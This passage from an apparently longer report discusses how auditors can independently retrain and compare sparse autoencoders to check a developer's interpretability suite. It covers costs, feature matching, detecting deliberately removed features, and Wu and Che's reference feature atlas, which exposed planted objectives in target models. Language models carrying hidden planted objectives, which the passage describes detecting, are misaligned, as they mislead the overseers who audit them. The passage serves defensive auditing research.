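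An auditor needs far fewer than 2,000 SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so covering the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer takes 96. If each SAE had 32,768 features and trained on a billion tokens, and all 96 shared a single run of the model, training them would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/370 of Gemma Scope's compute.

### Storing activations or generating them again

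Storage is the first obstacle, because activations take up far more space than text. At 2 bytes per number, a billion tokens of Llama 3.1 8B activations need

$$10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8 \text{ terabytes}$$

for one layer and one position within it. For all 96, the total is about 790 terabytes. Google stored its numbers at 4 bytes each, and 8 billion tokens for a single position in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes.

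Llama Scope generated activations during SAE training instead of reading them from disk. The language model fills a temporary store with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order because tokens from the same document have similar activations. When half of them are used up, the model runs again to refill the store. With this method, one A100, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) from 2020, is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model. Reading saved activations would require about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that delivers at least 500 megabytes per second.

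The drawback of generating activations during training is that the model has to run again for every new batch of SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They would still generate activations during training if disk space were short or if they knew the exact settings in advance, as an auditor copying the developer's settings does.

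Training many SAEs in the same run also reduces the waste. If the auditor trained the 96 SAEs one at a time, running the model only up to the layer each one needed, training would take about 950 billion operations per token. Training them all together takes about 170 billion, but it requires more memory. With the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter, 96 SAEs of that size need about 400 gigabytes, or at least six GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

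### What smaller teams have spent

Several research groups report how long their SAEs took to train. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (late 2025) compared many SAE designs. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used SAEs to choose training data for language models, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with another method over several widths, sparsity settings and random seeds. The H100 and H200 in the table are newer NVIDIA GPUs than the A100.

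| Source | What the team trained | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | One SAE on 1.5 billion tokens | about 12 H100-hours |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | One SAE on 300 million tokens | about 3 H100-hours |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, about 500 million tokens each | about 60 hours on two GPUs |
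| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE for layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 A100-hours |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Everything behind the published results | 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours |

These teams report training time but not cost. At 8 to 10 H100-hours per billion tokens, as in the first two rows, training 96 SAEs on a billion tokens each would take 770 to 960 H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $2,300 to $2,900. Training each SAE with three random seeds would triple the time and cost.

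Retraining would take more than the H200 total, which excludes the exploratory runs that an auditor new to this work would need. Scoring takes nearly as much compute as a short training run. In the first row's study, the SAEBench tests other than the label test take 1.5 to 3 H100-hours per SAE in total. The new features also need labels. Compute also varies a lot between similar projects. *Teach the Way It Thinks* used the same text to train SAEs for two models of similar size, and one SAE took three times as many GPU-hours as the other.

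The 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B seem to have taken little compute to train, probably because the team trained many of them on the same activations. Running the model separately for each SAE would have meant processing 15 billion tokens, which two GPUs could hardly do in 60 hours. The same 30 designs took 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 37 hours for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, so larger models generally take longer.

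For the largest open models, the main difficulty in training a sparse autoencoder is running the model itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 terabytes at 2 bytes each, as much as the memory of 40 H100s can hold.

### SAEs that individuals trained in 2026

Some outsiders have trained SAEs for recent models with modest equipment. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* covers one layer with 40,960 features and was trained on 200 million tokens of educational web text with a single 96-gigabyte workstation GPU. Its model card also mentions an earlier SAE that another outsider trained on about 50 million tokens, for the MLP output at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B.

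*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is much broader, covering all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model with 40,960 features per layer. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Saving the activations for all layers on that text would have taken about 72 terabytes, but one run of the model produces the activations for every layer at once. The maker wanted features for training a draft model, a small model that guesses a larger one's next words to speed it up, rather than for auditing. An SAE trained only on code may have no features for flattery or political bias.

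None of these SAEs can serve directly as a check on Alibaba's suite, because none covers a position that Qwen-Scope also covers. Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for Qwen3.8 or the 4B version of Qwen3.5, and for the 9B version it covers the residual stream but not the MLP output. The community's SAEs are useful for filling gaps, but an auditor who wants an independent SAE to compare with a developer's still has to train one.

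### Which layers, which text, how many seeds

In a partial replication, the auditor retrains a few SAEs at the places where the audit's conclusion depends on the developer's suite. If the auditor reports that a model shows no sign of flattery at layer 20, that layer needs an independent SAE. If the developer left out the layers where flattery should be easiest to see, independent SAEs are needed even more at those layers.

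The auditor can look for the right layers before training any SAEs, by comparing the model's raw activations. After training the layer 18 SAE for Qwen3.5-4B, its maker compared the model's average activations on correct and incorrect answers to maths problems at all 32 layers. The difference was greatest at layer 13, with an effect size of 1.39, compared with 1.29 at layer 18. The gap is small and comes from only 50 questions, but the maker recommends layers 13 to 15 for future SAEs about mathematics. An auditor could make the same comparison between prompts that provoke the suspected behaviour and ordinary prompts. Adding one or two layers at random, without telling the developer which, would make it harder for the developer to prepare only the layers that auditors usually check.

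The training text should include a public web collection, for general coverage, and conversations with the target model. An auditor can collect the conversations by having the model answer public prompts, as Google did for Gemma Scope 2. The text should also include prompts related to the suspected behaviour, because ordinary text contains few examples of a rare concept.

But the training mixture shouldn't lean too heavily towards the audit's subject. The maker of the Qwen3.8 suite trained each SAE on 50 million tokens of code and then on 60 million more. On the maker's measure of how well the SAEs preserve the model's written reasoning, the loss grew from 8.5% to 16%. The extra code seems to have made the SAEs worse at preserving written reasoning, even though it is close to code.

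The auditor should match the developer's width, number of active features and type of SAE, because otherwise a difference between the two dictionaries could come from the design. The auditor also needs at least two seeds per position, preferably three, because a single new SAE can't show how much honestly trained SAEs differ at that position. According to *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the Gemma Scope 2 release includes extra random seeds at four depths of each model, for one combination of width and L0. The auditor doesn't have to train these SAEs, but they come from the developer, so they can't replace the auditor's own.

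### Matching the two dictionaries

Feature 500 in one SAE has nothing to do with feature 500 in another, so the auditor has to pair them by direction. If $d_i$ is a feature direction in the developer's SAE and $d'_j$ runs over the directions in the auditor's, the best match for feature $i$ has similarity

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

The auditor can match features using Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold of 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Such matches almost never happen by chance. When He and colleagues drew 32,768 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the most similar pair reached only 0.09. Real activations favour some directions, so unrelated features probably resemble each other more than random directions do. In the same study, 36 features about wars, pandemics and other disasters all had similarities of at least 0.28 with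 one another. An auditor should therefore report the distribution of similarities, not only how many pass 0.7.

Two SAEs can capture the same information even when their features have low similarity. Suppose the developer's SAE has one feature for flattery, and the auditor's has separate features for flattering code, essays and business plans, at right angles to each other. If the flattery direction is an equal mixture of the three, its similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so it fails the test even though the three together reproduce it exactly. For each unmatched feature, the auditor should therefore check whether a few features in the other SAE add up to it. The auditor can also run both SAEs on the same text and correlate their activity. This second test is useful because He and colleagues warn that similarity between directions doesn't directly measure similarity in meaning.

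The auditor has to compare the two SAEs in both directions. Features that appear only in the developer's SAE are mostly harmless, but the developer may have removed those that appear only in the auditor's SAE, or its own SAE may never have learned them.

Retraining could also expose an altered SAE file. When Ahlers and colleagues altered SAEs, they retrained only the decoder, so an altered feature might match the auditor's feature well in its encoder direction but poorly in its decoder direction. Nobody has tested this, and a small alteration spread over many features might go undetected.

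Auditors can practise on two existing suites, Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, which both cover layer 19. They were trained on different text, one with the chat model and the other with the base model, so comparing them would show how much such differences matter.

### How much mismatch is suspicious

Honestly trained SAEs can share as few as 30 to 42% of their features, so no fixed percentage of shared features can separate an honest developer from a dishonest one. The auditor's own SAEs are a more useful baseline.

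If an auditor's three SAEs share 41 to 43% of their features with each other, and the developer's SAE shares 38 to 40% with each of them, the gap is unremarkable. If the developer's SAE shares only 20%, the auditor should look for an explanation, starting with a difference in training text. Training a fourth SAE on quite different public text would show how far text alone can lower the overlap. If that SAE also shares only about 20% with the other three, the mismatch is no longer evidence against the developer.

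The overall percentage can't reveal a few missing features, so the auditor should also check the features that appear in all three new SAEs. Features rarely appear in all three by chance, and an honest developer's SAE should contain most of them. Suppose there are 9,800 such features, and each has an independent 5% chance of being absent from an honest developer's SAE. That SAE would then lack about 490 of them. If 40 of the 9,800 concern the subject of the audit, about two of those should be missing. The probability of ten or more being missing by chance is only about 1 in 50,000.

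Apart from luck, related features can go missing together because the developer's training text contained little about their subject, so the 1 in 50,000 figure overstates the evidence for deliberate removal. A cluster of missing features is a reason to ask the developer for its training text and a list of removed features. It becomes a serious finding if suppressing those features in the model also changes the behaviour.

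### Adapting the downloaded suite

An auditor can continue training the downloaded SAEs on the target model instead of starting from random weights. Google did this for the chat models in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base-model SAEs speeds up training, makes it easier to reach the intended number of active features and keeps the base and chat versions directly comparable. They also cite earlier results suggesting that few features need replacing when moving from a base model to its chat version. The outside developer who adapted SAEs for a small Gemma 4 chat model used about 25 million tokens, an eighth of what it took to train the layer 18 SAE for Qwen3.5-4B from scratch.

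This is a good way to fix an unintentional mismatch between the suite and the target model. It might also help with long documents, where Llama Scope's error rises somewhat. He et al. expect a little further training to be enough to fix this.

Adapting a released SAE by training it further on new text is a poor way to check a developer's honesty, because the adapted SAE may keep the gaps of the original. Its feature directions tend to stay close to their starting values. When Google trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once, it started them from finished single-layer SAEs, and the directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end. If the developer removed a feature, the adapted SAE would recover it only if the new text contained the concept and a spare feature came to represent it during training. Matching the adapted SAE against the original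 would also give a high overlap whatever the developer had removed.

An auditor could measure how serious this is by deleting a known feature from the downloaded copy, adapting the copy and checking whether the feature returns. If the feature hasn't returned after 25 million tokens, a feature the developer deleted probably wouldn't either.

### Reference feature atlases

Wu and Che, of Rutgers University and NVIDIA Research, propose a way to avoid both the developer's suite and most of the retraining. Their reference feature atlas is a single dictionary for a panel of models from several developers. It needs to be trained and labeled only once, and auditors can then use it for each new target. This is the shared dictionary whose unexplained remainder revealed planted objectives in two target models.

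The atlas in the experiments had 65,536 features and came from 150 million tokens of web text. To attach a new target, the auditor runs the panel and the target on the same documents and aligns their tokens, because the models split text differently. The atlas then gives the active features at each token, and the auditor fits one matrix that predicts the target's activations from those features. Attaching a Mistral model took 300 documents, or 52,622 tokens, while training a new SAE for comparison took 400 million tokens.

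The labels also transfer to other models. Wu and Che found atlas features that were more active when a model was about to refuse a harmful request. Amplifying ten of them raised the refusal rate from 28% to 58% in the Mistral model and from 74% to 98% in a Qwen model, neither of which was used to train the atlas applied to it. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

The main attraction for auditing is that the audited company has no control over the dictionary as long as its models aren't in the panel. The planted-objective results are also promising, since on the Mistral targets the remainder did better than both an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder trained on the target and one other model. The crosscoder ranked the objective 9th on average, and the ranks from both the crosscoder and the ordinary SAE varied by five or six places between runs.

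The comparison favoured the atlas in some ways. The ordinary SAE had only 4,096 features, far fewer than the SAEs in a released suite, and a wider one might have done better. The small SAE trained on the remainder also learned from transcripts that contained the planted objective, while the ordinary SAE's 400 million tokens of training text must have been mostly about other things. Part of the atlas's advantage may come from those transcripts, and an auditor could train a small SAE on suspicious transcripts without any atlas.

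Wu and Che ran one audit of a behaviour that nobody had planted, in the released Qwen2.5-7B. The model always refused one set of their chosen political prompts, and it always framed its answers to another set around law and order instead of individual rights. The remainder contained related features about emergency powers and suspending the media during unrest. Suppressing them lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 64% and the law-and-order share from 100% to 42%, with essentially no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. This is closer to a real audit than most of the evidence on SAEs. But the behaviour was already visible in the answers, so the features helped explain it more than discover it, and there was no known right answer to check against.

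The Qwen case also shows that an audit's results depend on which models are in the panel. Replacing the Qwen model's activations with the atlas's version raised its loss by 1.04, compared with 0.27 for Mistral, so the atlas left much more of Qwen unexplained. Some of that will be harmless peculiarities that an auditor has to sort through. Wu and Che point out that if the panel had contained more closely related models, the atlas might have included the political features. An audit can also miss a fault that every panel model shares. If all of them flatter users, the atlas has features for flattery and the target's flattery won't stand out.

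### Closed models

Everything so far assumes that the auditor can run the model. For a closed model, only the developer can supply activations, and Wu and Che's method has the same limit. The methods differ in how much data the developer has to hand over. At 8 kilobytes per token, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 400 million tokens of activations fill about 3.3 terabytes for one layer. The 52,622 tokens used to attach Mistral to the atlas fill about 430 megabytes, small enough to send as a single download. Closed models probably have longer activations, but the ratio between the two sizes would be similar.

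The developer could export the model's activations on text that the auditor chooses, though it may object that activations reveal more about a model than its answers do. It could instead give the auditor secure access to run training code on the developer's computers, and let only the finished SAE or the audit's results be taken out. The developer could also train the SAEs itself, following the auditor's instructions. This is the easiest option to arrange, but the auditor would again have to trust the developer.

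Under any of these arrangements, the auditor has to check that the activations come from the model the public uses. An auditor with secure access could run the rest of the model on the supplied activations and compare the resulting next-word probabilities with those from the public service, if the service provides them. The auditor should also choose the text at the last moment. Without such checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme would grade the evidence at most 1 out of 3.

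There is some support for this kind of access. Seth and Sankarapu propose letting evaluators train classifiers on a model's activations, which would also let them train SAEs. From 2028, the Illinois law gives auditors all reasonably necessary materials, but nobody has tested whether that includes activations. Anthropic's auditing game showed that such access is technically possible, though a company under audit may be less helpful.

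A public or jointly funded body could also train suites for many companies' models with one published recipe. Each company would give the body access once, instead of negotiating with every auditor, and the body could afford to train several seeds per layer. No government or charity appears to have commissioned such a suite for a closed model. For open models, Llama Scope comes closest, since its makers have no known tie to Meta. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic both support Neuronpedia, so a charity and a developer can fund the same interpretability service.

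Joint funding would need rules about who pays. If one developer provided most of the money, the body would have a reason to keep that developer happy, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors not depend on a single client. Auditors who all used the same suite would also miss the same things. The body should therefore publish its training text and code, as the Llama Scope team did, so that others can train their own SAEs to compare.
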